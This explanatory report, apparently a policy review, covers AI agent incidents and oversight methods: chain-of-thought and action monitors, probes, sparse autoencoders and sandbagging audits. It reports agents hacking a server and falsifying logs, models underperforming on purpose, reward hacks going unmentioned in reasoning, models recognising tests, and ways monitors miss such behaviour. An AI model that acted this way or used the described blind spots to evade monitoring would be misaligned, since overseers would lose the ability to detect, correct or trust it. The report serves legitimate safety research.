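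In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had also falsified the record of what they did, so that it showed a different command or result from the real one. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were all small, fairly obvious tests, but better forgeries would have been harder to find. OpenAI writes that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered results that Wijk and colleagues found in the transcripts OpenAI gave them.

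On balance, the rival reading explains most of the delay before the break-in. In May and June, staff had seen agent behavior that they should have stopped, and more readable agents wouldn't have helped because staff already had the main facts. Opacity better explains the restart on 7 July, since nobody could tell from what the agents had done to the server why they had done it or whether they would do it again. From 8 July the evidence was readable, and OpenAI had a tool that could have read it, but no one read it.

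Better security might have prevented the whole incident, but Cotra told Axios that relying on it alone is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much better at finding holes six months later. The employee who spoke to Booth similarly said that it is impossible to patch everything a creative AI can do.

### Whether monitoring would have led to an earlier stop

OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring written reasoning, had it been running in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The first data left Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, so the alert would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. By then, agents had been on the internet for about 52 hours and had been exchanging messages for more than 36 hours. The claim seems likely enough, because the monitor would have had about two days to detect something that many agents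 were discussing openly.

However, the claim is about a system that OpenAI did not have in July. The company says that when it reviewed the incident, it made its monitors better at finding this sort of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". It doesn't say how much of that improvement went into the system it now uses. A monitor adjusted to catch one incident will do well on that incident and may do worse on the next. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, so nobody can tell how many other alerts the team would have had to deal with that week. Wijk and colleagues did not test the claim.

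OpenAI says that one safeguard on its commercial products, a filter for dangerous hacking requests, would have flagged the models' ExploitGym responses as unsafe. But ExploitGym tasks require hacking, so the filter would presumably flag honest attempts too, and flagging every run doesn't help anyone decide which to stop. OpenAI's claim about another of these safeguards, "auto-review", is more useful. It has another model check actions that need special permission before they happen. OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tried.

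Even a timely alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it. If they had taken five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests, as they did on 19 July, they would have started at least 18 hours before the break-in. If they had responded as they did on 27 June, the attack would have gone ahead. OpenAI's new rule, to pause an agent after 30 minutes of doubt, is meant to prevent a repeat of that decision. The claim about monitoring is therefore plausible as far as raising the alarm is concerned, but stopping the agents depends on people following a rule that didn't exist at the time.

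### Similar delays at Anthropic

Anthropic has also learned late what its agents were doing. According to Booth, the company disclosed in April 2026 that it had discovered its model Mythos's unauthorised access after the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park. In Anthropic's hacking tests, described earlier, the evidence was also readable, but nobody read it until July.

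## Monitoring what an agent does and writes

Agents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic write far more than people can read, so developers now have one AI model read the records of another. AISI says this is typical and is used alongside older kinds of security and network monitoring.

### How a monitor works

The usual arrangement has five steps:

1. The software around the agent records each command the agent gives, the result that comes back and, in many systems, the reasoning the agent wrote beforehand.
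2. A second model receives some or all of this record, with a description of the agent's task and instructions on what to look for. AISI lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved.
3. The second model scores how suspicious the record is.
4. If the score passes a threshold, the software raises an alarm.
5. The alarm sets off an automatic safeguard, such as blocking an action or pausing the agent, or it goes to a person who reads the record and decides what to do.

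How long this takes depends mainly on when the second model checks the agent. It can check each action before the agent carries it out, so that a correct alarm comes before the harm, or it can read the record afterwards, while the agent keeps working. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, notes that checking beforehand causes prohibitive delays at scale.

Whether the delay is worth accepting depends on how much harm a run could do. If an agent takes 500 actions in an eight-hour day and each check delays it by five seconds, the checks add about 42 minutes, or 9% of the day. In example A, a harmful run destroys as much value as 500 days' work creates, and the switch is worth 0.38 less if it stops the agent after 80% of the harm than if it stops it in time. Waiting for the checks is clearly worthwhile there. If a harmful run destroyed only 50 days' worth of work, even perfectly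 timed stops would gain about 0.04, which is less than the value lost to the delay.

When an alarm goes to a person, the person can add much more delay than the machine, as happened in July. AISI has also had to deal with delay in its own work. In August 2026 it reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring among the changes AISI made before resuming them.

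Computing costs depend on how much of the record the monitor reads each time. If it rereads the whole record at each of 500 steps, it reads the average step about 250 times. Sending it only the latest few steps takes far less computing, but then it may miss an agent that drifts gradually from its task. In example A, with 95% detection and timely stops, a company could spend up to 0.465 of a day's work on monitoring each run and still come out ahead, so cost is a weak reason not to monitor an agent that could do that much damage.

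### Which runs the monitor covers

A monitor can't raise an alarm about a run it never reads. If it reads only half the runs in example A, chosen without regard to risk, the switch loses half its value, just as it does when staff dismiss half the alarms. In practice, gaps in coverage are unlikely to be random. OpenAI's monitors did not run on its hacking tests, where the agents had the most reason to attack something. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of work inside OpenAI, starting on 21 July, much of it spent estimating what fraction of the company's agent activity the monitoring covered.

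Some overseers can't read an agent's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning rather than the reasoning itself, and that some of Anthropic's models omit the reasoning by default. A firm that builds an agent on one of these models can watch what the agent does, but has to rely on the developer to monitor its reasoning.

Even with full access, monitoring written reasoning works only if several conditions hold. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five in sequence, the last of which is that the monitor catches the harm, and recommends looking for the earliest failure when several conditions seem to have failed. If each condition held in 95% of the harmful runs where the previous ones held, all five would hold in only 77% of harmful runs, which is below the roughly 80% that example B requires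 for the agent to be worth running.

The main options affect the worth of a switch in different ways:

| | Tests before release | Watching actions in use | Reading actions and reasoning in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Low for harm that appears only in real use | High when the act itself looks wrong | Higher if the model writes down its purpose |
| False alarms | May hold up a release | Odd but innocent actions set them off | Context removes some, and idle thoughts add others |
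| Delay | None, if the fault appears in testing | From seconds to days | Sometimes shorter, because a plan comes before the act |
| Activity covered | No real use | Whatever the system records | Only models whose reasoning the overseer can read |
| Computing cost | Paid for each new version | Paid for every run | Higher, because there is more to read |

### What actions alone can show

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for AISI and conclude in *Loss of Oversight* (2026) that watching an agent's actions provides a minimum level of oversight. It works for tasks where a harmful act is obviously incriminating, but it isn't sufficient by itself. A command that deletes a customer database needs little interpretation, but a monitor may not be able to tell whether a small change to a program is a repair or a deliberate weakness without knowing why the agent made it.

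Published detection rates vary widely, even for a single system. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes an AISI exercise in which one team repeatedly tested a monitor and another team improved it. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the monitor missed 67% of the harmful behaviour at first and 6% after three rounds. In example A, with timely stops, that improvement would raise the value of the switch from about 0.16 to 0.46. Ordinary engineering can therefore add a good deal of safety without new insight into how models work.

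The difficulty of the test matters just as much. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* that another AISI study found one retired monitor missed at most 0.5% of harmful actions in standard tests but 23% in harder ones. Suppose the company in example B relied on the standard result, and the false alarm rate was 1%. It would expect to gain about 0.96 per run from the agent. If real cases resembled the harder tests, it would lose 0.17 per run and should never have switched the agent on.

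According to 凤凰网科技, recent models in AISI's simulated tests were considerably more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. The experts AISI interviewed disagree about whether watching actions, combined with safeguards such as blocking or undoing suspicious ones, will be enough to prevent harm. AISI points out that the answer determines how much evidence developers need that the model itself is trustworthy.

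### Good behaviour in a test

Developers also test a model for faults before anyone uses it for real work. They give it staged tasks, including some designed to provide opportunities to misbehave, and examine what it does. If they find a fault at this stage, stopping the model causes almost no disruption because nobody depends on it yet. But passing the tests is good evidence of safety only if the model would behave the same way outside them.

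AI models now often suspect that they are being tested. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful tendency, which would show up in 90% of tests if the model didn't suspect it was being tested. Suppose also that a harmless model always passes. After one pass, the developers' estimate should fall from 10% to about 1%. But if a harmful model recognises the test 96% of the time and always passes when it does, a pass should lower the estimate only to 9.7%, so the developers learn almost nothing from it.

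This is close to the worst case. A model that wonders whether it is in a test hasn't necessarily concluded that it is, and may not behave differently even if it has. Repeating the test would also help. In the example, a harmful model still reveals itself in 3.6% of tests, so 100 independent tests would expose it about 97% of the time. But that calculation assumes the model suspects nothing in the other 4% of runs, and the developers know only that it didn't write about any suspicion in those runs.

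Researchers rely on a model's written reasoning to measure test awareness. Much of what they know about sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test, also depends on this reasoning, according to *Evaluation Awareness* by the policy research group IAPS. If a future model stopped mentioning tests, the measured rate of test awareness would fall, and developers might take this as good news. IAPS also points out that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that tested those same models, which would give a misaligned model an opportunity to interfere.

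Monitoring a model in use avoids part of this problem because it observes real tasks. If a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching, and constant monitoring makes it think so all the time, the overseer still gets the good behaviour. But a model may also change what it writes. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor was present.

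### Why written reasoning helps

Taylor and colleagues call written reasoning the most informative signal that monitors currently have. Two agents may give the same command for different reasons, which they may state in the text before it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* reports that models that misbehaved in experiments often wrote things like "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". Citing Baker and colleagues (2025), it argues that monitors that read such text could catch misbehaviour more effectively than those that see only actions.

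Reading an agent's reasoning helps to the extent that it exposes harmful runs that a monitor of its actions misses. Suppose the action monitor catches 60% of harmful runs. If reading the reasoning catches 60% of the rest, the two together catch 84%, which is enough to make the agent in example B worth running. If it catches only 20% of the rest, the total is 68% and the agent should stay off.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives two reasons to expect useful information in a model's written reasoning. The weaker reason is that models tend to think out loud even when they don't have to. The stronger one is that some reasoning has to be written down because of the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading models. A transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers each time it produces a piece of text. A result computed in a high layer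 can reach a lower one only as part of the text that the model reads on its next pass. Any sufficiently long chain of steps, each depending on the one before, must therefore go through the text at some point, with the text serving as the model's working memory.

An agent that needed a long and careful plan to do serious harm would have to write some of it down. That would be very valuable to an overseer, because the most elaborate schemes would leave the most evidence. The paper acknowledges gaps in this argument, though. The text might have a meaning that people can't decode. The part the model has to write might look innocent while the incriminating part stays inside the model. And some serious harms need hardly any reasoning, especially once people have given an agent a lot of access, such as permission to delete backups.

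### Measuring whether reasoning can be monitored

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI set out to measure this directly. They define monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict some specified property of what an agent does. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reuses six of their tests and explains how they work. One model does a task. A second model reads the first one's reasoning, without seeing its final answer, and has to predict something about its behaviour. The tests cover three kinds of prediction:

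- Whether something outside the question influenced the answer. For example, researchers add a hint to a difficult science question, or give the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose.
- What steps the model took, such as which theorems it used to solve a maths problem.
- What the model will end up doing, such as claiming to have finished a task when it lacked the information it needed.

The last kind is the most directly useful to an overseer with an off switch. The influence tests matter because an answer can be harmless while the reason for it is worrying, as *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) observes. The paper's other lesson, stated in its title, is that a model may have to write out its working to solve a problem and still leave out the fact that the overseer wants to know.

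OpenAI has since released data and code for these tests. The company says the release is meant to let others track monitorability over time, and that it has also added results for several older models to their published safety documents. Such tests are fairly elaborate, so *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a simpler check, in which an ordinary language model rates whether the reasoning is legible and covers what a reader would need. Developers can use these ratings to notice reasoning getting shorter or stranger, but not to establish that a clear and apparently complete explanation is true.

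### What happens when training rewards clean reasoning

Developers who have a monitor that spots bad intentions may be tempted to use it in training, penalising any model whose reasoning sets it off. A model can avoid the penalty either by not misbehaving or by misbehaving without writing about it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, citing Baker and colleagues, warns that such training might make written reasoning a less faithful record of how a model reaches its decisions.

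*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures that Google DeepMind published from its analysis of a small training run in which the grading put pressure on the model's reasoning. The company looked for reward hacks, which are ways of getting a good score without doing the task properly. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the grading no longer had access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant.

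These numbers would mislead an overseer who relied on the text. If hacking rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, but the number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80. The overseer would see a 10% fall and might conclude that training was working.

This pressure can also arise by accident. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* explains that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give pleasant answers may make its reasoning more pleasant too. If developers use a monitor to find and repair the tasks on which models cheat openly, the remaining cheating may be the kind that models don't mention in their reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that faulty rewards alone can make reasoning harder to monitor.

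Small amounts of training pressure on a model's reasoning don't necessarily make the reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini, and found no clear loss of monitorability. It couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects enough pressure to cause a loss.

There is some evidence that training can restore lost monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, in one case because of training against a monitor, and it helped in all three. This is encouraging, but a model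 that can plan without writing out its reasoning could still do so after this training.

An overseer with an off switch should respond to an alarm by stopping the agent and finding out what went wrong, and should be very careful about using the alarm in training. Training on alarms too eagerly may make them less frequent while the agent does more harm.

### Reasoning that a model never writes down

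The argument from necessity weakens as models do more within a single pass. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra can solve 40-minute maths problems without writing any steps. This ability seems to improve with general progress in AI. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, identifies lower perplexity as one factor that makes a model better at unwritten reasoning. Lower perplexity means the model is better at predicting text before it receives any further training. Some changes of architecture also help.

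Perplexity is close to what developers most want to improve, so they can't easily avoid this effect. draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and asks every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models. draganover also cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that sends information through some of the same layers repeatedly. If the report is right, it would directly weaken the argument from necessity, because the model could carry out a longer chain of steps before it had to write anything.

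Wang and colleagues also looked at how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. As recently as March 2026, the evidence was comforting. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noticed that they were failing but didn't correct it. In one small model, control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

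By November the evidence was more mixed. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its reasoning, as can training on text generated by other models. AISI found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they have difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet.

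A model's control over its reasoning is only a rough guide to its monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared the two across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kinds of control and monitoring measured. A model that can write in lowercase on request might have no tendency to hide anything. Wang and colleagues accept that both their measures are imperfect, but conclude that together they suggest that models become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

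OpenAI itself says that Astra's reasoning is significantly harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and Google DeepMind says something similar about Gemini 4 Argon, according to 凤凰网科技. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist co-authored the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

### How long monitoring will stay useful

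Monitoring is probably the most useful thing an overseer can add to an off switch today. AISI judged in May that existing techniques largely work well for current systems. In the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the agents wrote their reasoning plainly, and a monitor that read it promptly could have given someone a reason to use the switch. Such a monitor would have required no scientific advance.

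But the same evidence can also be read to mean that developers have come to depend on written reasoning just as it becomes less useful for monitoring. *Astra is hard to monitor* makes this criticism of OpenAI. The company reads its models' reasoning to monitor them in use and to investigate incidents, and it also relied on that reasoning for key evidence that Astra is well behaved. A decline would weaken both the monitoring and the evidence that weak monitoring is acceptable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than AISI had expected seven months earlier.

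A possible reply is that models may be becoming better behaved at the same time. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, describes the two trends as a seesaw. In the earlier calculation, if stops are timely, the expected harm that remains is p(1 − q)L, the probability of harm times the share missed times the loss. If detection fell from 95% to 50%, the share missed would rise from 5% to 50%, and harmful runs would have to become ten times rarer to keep the expected harm the same. That could happen, but an overseer who misses half of all harmful runs would have trouble telling whether it had.

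凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still expects monitoring to work where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. The decline matters most for agents that are worth running only because they are monitored. If detection fell from 95% to 75%, the switch in example A would lose about a fifth of its value, and the company could carry on much as before. In example B, the agent would no longer be worth running, but a company relying on last year's measurement of its monitor would keep running it and lose about 0.27 per run.

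## Inspecting a model's internals

A monitor that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning can't detect a harmful aim until the agent does or writes something suspicious. An agent with such an aim might behave well for months and then do all its damage in one step. Its activations could in principle reveal the aim earlier, when shutting it down would still prevent all the harm.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of what inspection can add. The researchers asked two models whether they had a particular hidden goal. Both said no, but one had been trained to have it. With the written reasoning removed, nothing in the text distinguished the false denials from the true ones. A classifier that read the models' activations caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged about 3% of the true ones.

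Only someone with access to a model's activations can inspect its internals. That means the developer or, if the weights are public, anyone who runs the model. A company that rents a closed model over the internet does not receive the activations.

### A linear probe

The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe. At each point in a text, each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, usually thousands of them. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Building one to detect lies takes four steps:

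1. Collect statements that are known to be honest or dishonest.
2. Run the model on each statement and record the activations at one layer.
3. Fit the weights so that dishonest statements get high totals and honest ones get low totals.
4. Run the probe on a large amount of harmless text, and set the alarm threshold so that only, say, 1% of it scores higher.

Imagine a layer with just two numbers. They average (1, 2) on honest statements and (3, 1) on dishonest ones, and training arrives at the total

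z = 2h₁ − h₂ − 2.5

The probe converts the score z into a probability of dishonesty with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A typical honest statement has z = −2.5, which gives 8%, and a typical dishonest one has z = 2.5, which gives 92%. If the model reports that it has finished a job and its activations are (2.8, 1.6), then z = 1.5 and the probability is 82%. But if 1% of harmless passages score above 85%, an overseer who wants a 1% false alarm rate has to set the threshold at 85%, and the probe won't flag this report.

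The probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be honesty. If the dishonest examples happen to be longer, the probe may partly measure length. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to prevent this by training on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, with equal numbers of honest and dishonest transcripts and controls for length.

Lying is also narrower than deception. People can deceive each other with true statements, and an agent can copy a secret file without stating anything. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) retests eight earlier probes and points out that some presented as deception probes are in effect lie detectors.

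### From a reading to a stop

Hollinsworth and colleagues have a method for dealing with silent misbehaviour, which turns each of the agent's actions into a statement that a lie detector can check. After each action, software adds a question to the record, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" It fills in the answer "No", then "Yes", and compares the probe's scores for the two. If the score passes the threshold, the software could pause the agent before its next action.

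The test agents had an ordinary task and a hidden side task. The best probes scored a random harmful step above a random harmless one 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only actions. The difference was larger at a false alarm rate of 1%, where the best probe on one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor running on another large model, Kimi K3. The probe also needs far less extra computation, because the agent has to compute its activations anyway.

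These results are impressive, but they probably overstate how well the probes work. The researchers set the 1% threshold on the same steps they used for the test, so the false alarm rate could be higher in real use. The agents also had explicit instructions to pursue the side task, and a model that acquired a harmful aim in training might represent its actions differently.

*AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for falsified reports that does almost as well by the first measure, ranking a deceptive example above a neutral one 97.9% of the time. But it catches only 56.8% of deceptive runs at a false alarm rate of 2% per turn, and 18.9% at 1% per turn. If those false alarm rates were per run, the switch in example A would be worth 0.26 at the 2% setting and 0.08 at the 1% setting. In runs of ten turns with independent false alarms, it would be worth about 0.10 at the 2% setting and nothing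 at the 1% setting.

This probe judged a Gemini agent by reading the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. Outsiders can't see Gemini's activations, so the researchers replayed the agent's transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash. This method can show that a transcript registers as deceptive in another model's activations, but it can't reveal information represented only in Gemini's.

### Searching for features

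A probe tests whether a model's internal activations encode a particular concept, which a researcher has to choose in advance. Feature search tries to list the concepts a model uses without researchers specifying them first.

Single neurons are usually hard to interpret. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company found a few neurons with clear meanings, but that most responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons, which researchers call superposition.

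A sparse autoencoder, a second and simpler network, tries to separate the patterns again. It rewrites the activations x as a sum

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the pattern for one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Training penalises errors in the sum and also penalises a large total of the f's, which favours explanations that use few features.

For example, suppose two neurons represent three concepts: bridges as (1, 0), the French language as (0, 1), and mistakes in computer programs as (0.6, 0.8). If the model's activations are (1.2, 1.6), that could mean 1.2 of "bridge" plus 1.6 of "French", with a total strength of 2.8, or 2 of "mistake". The autoencoder selects the second explanation because its total is lower. Someone who read the neurons one at a time would have concluded that the model was representing bridges and French.

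The features come without names, so an AI model usually reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a label for it. Researchers can then test the label by strengthening the feature and seeing what changes. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Groups of connected features, called circuits, can show the steps between a model's input and its answer. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activates "Texas" before it answers "Austin".

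An overseer could list worrying features, measure how active they are in ordinary work, and pause the agent when one is unusually active. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, mentions features labelled "avoiding suspicion" and "rootkit/backdoor". But a feature for avoiding suspicion might also be active when a model summarises a detective novel, because the label describes a concept, which a model can use without having the corresponding aim.

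### Looking for a planted aim

Researchers test these methods by giving a model a hidden objective and asking others to find it. In the best-known case, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its work was scored, and then to conceal this (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025). Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

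Amodei writes that some teams used interpretability tools productively in the audit. Other techniques did not require inspecting the model's internals. One was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned to hide when responding as the assistant.

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation, and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, in which a helper model wrote many openings for the model under investigation to continue.

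Tools that used activations did less well. On one of the easier groups of models, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained most strongly not to confess, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points, partly because noisy tools can distract an investigator from better ideas.

Features helped the agent find one hidden behaviour but not another. Some of the models were quietly sceptical of AI regulation. In one version, the agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation, 8 with features and 15 with the helper-model tool. The features led it to ask about policy. Other models cheated on programming tasks by writing the tests' expected answers into their code. Features relating to the format of programming problems were active, but they didn't indicate cheating, and the agent kept asking general questions about code and missed it.

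### When investigators did not trust the probe

Deliberate underperformance is hard to detect from outside, because a model that fails a test on purpose can look like one that can't pass it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game that AISI ran with other organisations to see whether investigators could tell the two apart. A red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, did worse on some tests unless the input contained a secret password. The other three were harmless, but two of those had odd behaviours designed to arouse suspicion.

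A blue team had 160 hours of work to identify the underperforming models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models.

| Model | What it did | Suspicion before training | Suspicion after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking tests | 93% | 49% |
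| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

By the rules of the game, the blue team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". (The rules rewarded confident accusations, so the team probably exaggerated its suspicions.)

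The probes correctly flagged Cedar, giving it high deception scores across many of its tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the blue team wasn't sure what the probes were measuring and gave more weight to the transcripts. Their doubts were reasonable, because the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and its habit of repeating the options in multiple-choice questions. The red team had trained Baobab to do both in order to trigger the probes.

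The probes failed completely on Oak. Later analysis found that Oak's deception scores were no higher when it was underperforming than when it had the password. Probes trained specifically on deliberate underperformance also failed on Oak.

After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders and found features related to programming errors, hedging and refusal in both underperforming models. But the original model that Cedar and Oak came from had not been trained to underperform, and its most active feature during the tests related to refusing unethical requests, although it hadn't refused anything. An investigator who saw this might well have wrongly accused it of underperforming.

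The most effective method was to train a model on one correct demonstration of a task. This restored both underperforming models to full performance on that task without anyone having to diagnose the fault. It also improved some harmless models, so it was less useful for identifying which models had been holding back.

### What inspection has found in current models

Anthropic publishes a system card, a document of test results, with each major model. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. It adds that its interpretability analyses indicate the model was aware that these actions were transgressive while it took them. This is useful because someone who thought the model was making innocent mistakes might try to fix them with clearer instructions. However, Anthropic used inspection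 to explain the actions after they had happened.

Inspection has also shown that models suspect they are being tested more often than they say so in their output. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of its behavioural tests, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

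A developer that relied on written reasoning alone would miss some of these cases. But Cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. The difference matters because a model is dangerous if it is more careful in tests than in real work, but not if it just answers more formally.

To check whether a model behaves well because it believes it is being tested, researchers can change its activations directly. They find a pattern associated with this belief, subtract it while the model works, and see whether the model behaves worse. Such simple interventions were more effective than more complex methods in Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model, according to a summary of Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

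None of this has brought Anthropic close to certainty. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, concludes that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", but the separate grounds for this, including the company's assessment of the models themselves, each support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as it notes in a September system card. The report attributes this change to the incidents in cybersecurity tests, which the company discovered by reading transcripts.

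### Amodei and Nanda on how far inspection can go

In 2025 Amodei argued that developers urgently need something like an MRI scanner for AI, which could examine a model for tendencies to lie or seek power. He thought behaviour couldn't settle whether a model has these tendencies, because deceit is what developers are trying to find, and he compared relying on behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He said he would bet strongly that inspection could reliably diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect "most model problems" by 2027. He worried that extremely capable AI might arrive before inspection was reliable, perhaps in 2026 or 2027.

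Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once held much the same view. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he replied that it rests on a double standard, because its supporters focus on the flaws of watching behaviour and assume that inspection has no equally deep flaws. Superposition makes activations hard to separate, and even the best tools make errors when they reconstruct them.

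His most troublesome objection is that finding a circuit for deception would be good evidence that a model deceives, but failing to find one may only mean that the search missed it. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one of its models, but he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If a search covers 3% of the places where a harmful aim could be and finds nothing, a developer who began by thinking there was a 10% chance of such an aim should still think there is a 9.7% chance. In practice, a search should do somewhat better than this, because it probably finds the most prominent features first and an aim may involve many features at once.

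One reader of Nanda's post suggested running only the parts of a model that people understand. This would avoid the need to prove a negative, but people would have to understand nearly all of the model before those parts were worth using.

Amodei and Nanda could both be right. Amodei hopes to detect most problems, while Nanda doubts that people can get something like a 99.9% chance of preventing catastrophe from an AI far cleverer than they are. Nanda also wants developers to use inspection alongside other imperfect methods, because its errors may differ from those of the other methods.

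The earlier calculation supports him. In example B, the action and reasoning monitors together catch 68% of harmful runs, which leaves the agent too dangerous to use. A probe that caught half of the harmful runs they missed would raise the total to 84%. Even if the probe increased the false alarm rate from 1% to 2%, the agent would become worth running, with a gain of about 0.17 per run. If the probe missed the same runs as the other monitors, the total would stay at 68%.

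Results since 2025 have favoured the less ambitious tools. Probes now compete with text monitors. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group of models in Sheshadri and colleagues' audits. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described himself as "a big convert to probes", which he called boring but effective. But he told a reader of his post that he "would be shocked" if probes could reach more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models.

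### Planted aims and aims that arise in training

All the detection rates for hidden aims come from models in which someone planted the aim, because otherwise no one would know whether the inspection was right. The rates therefore don't measure how well inspection finds aims that nobody intended, which is what an overseer would most like to know.

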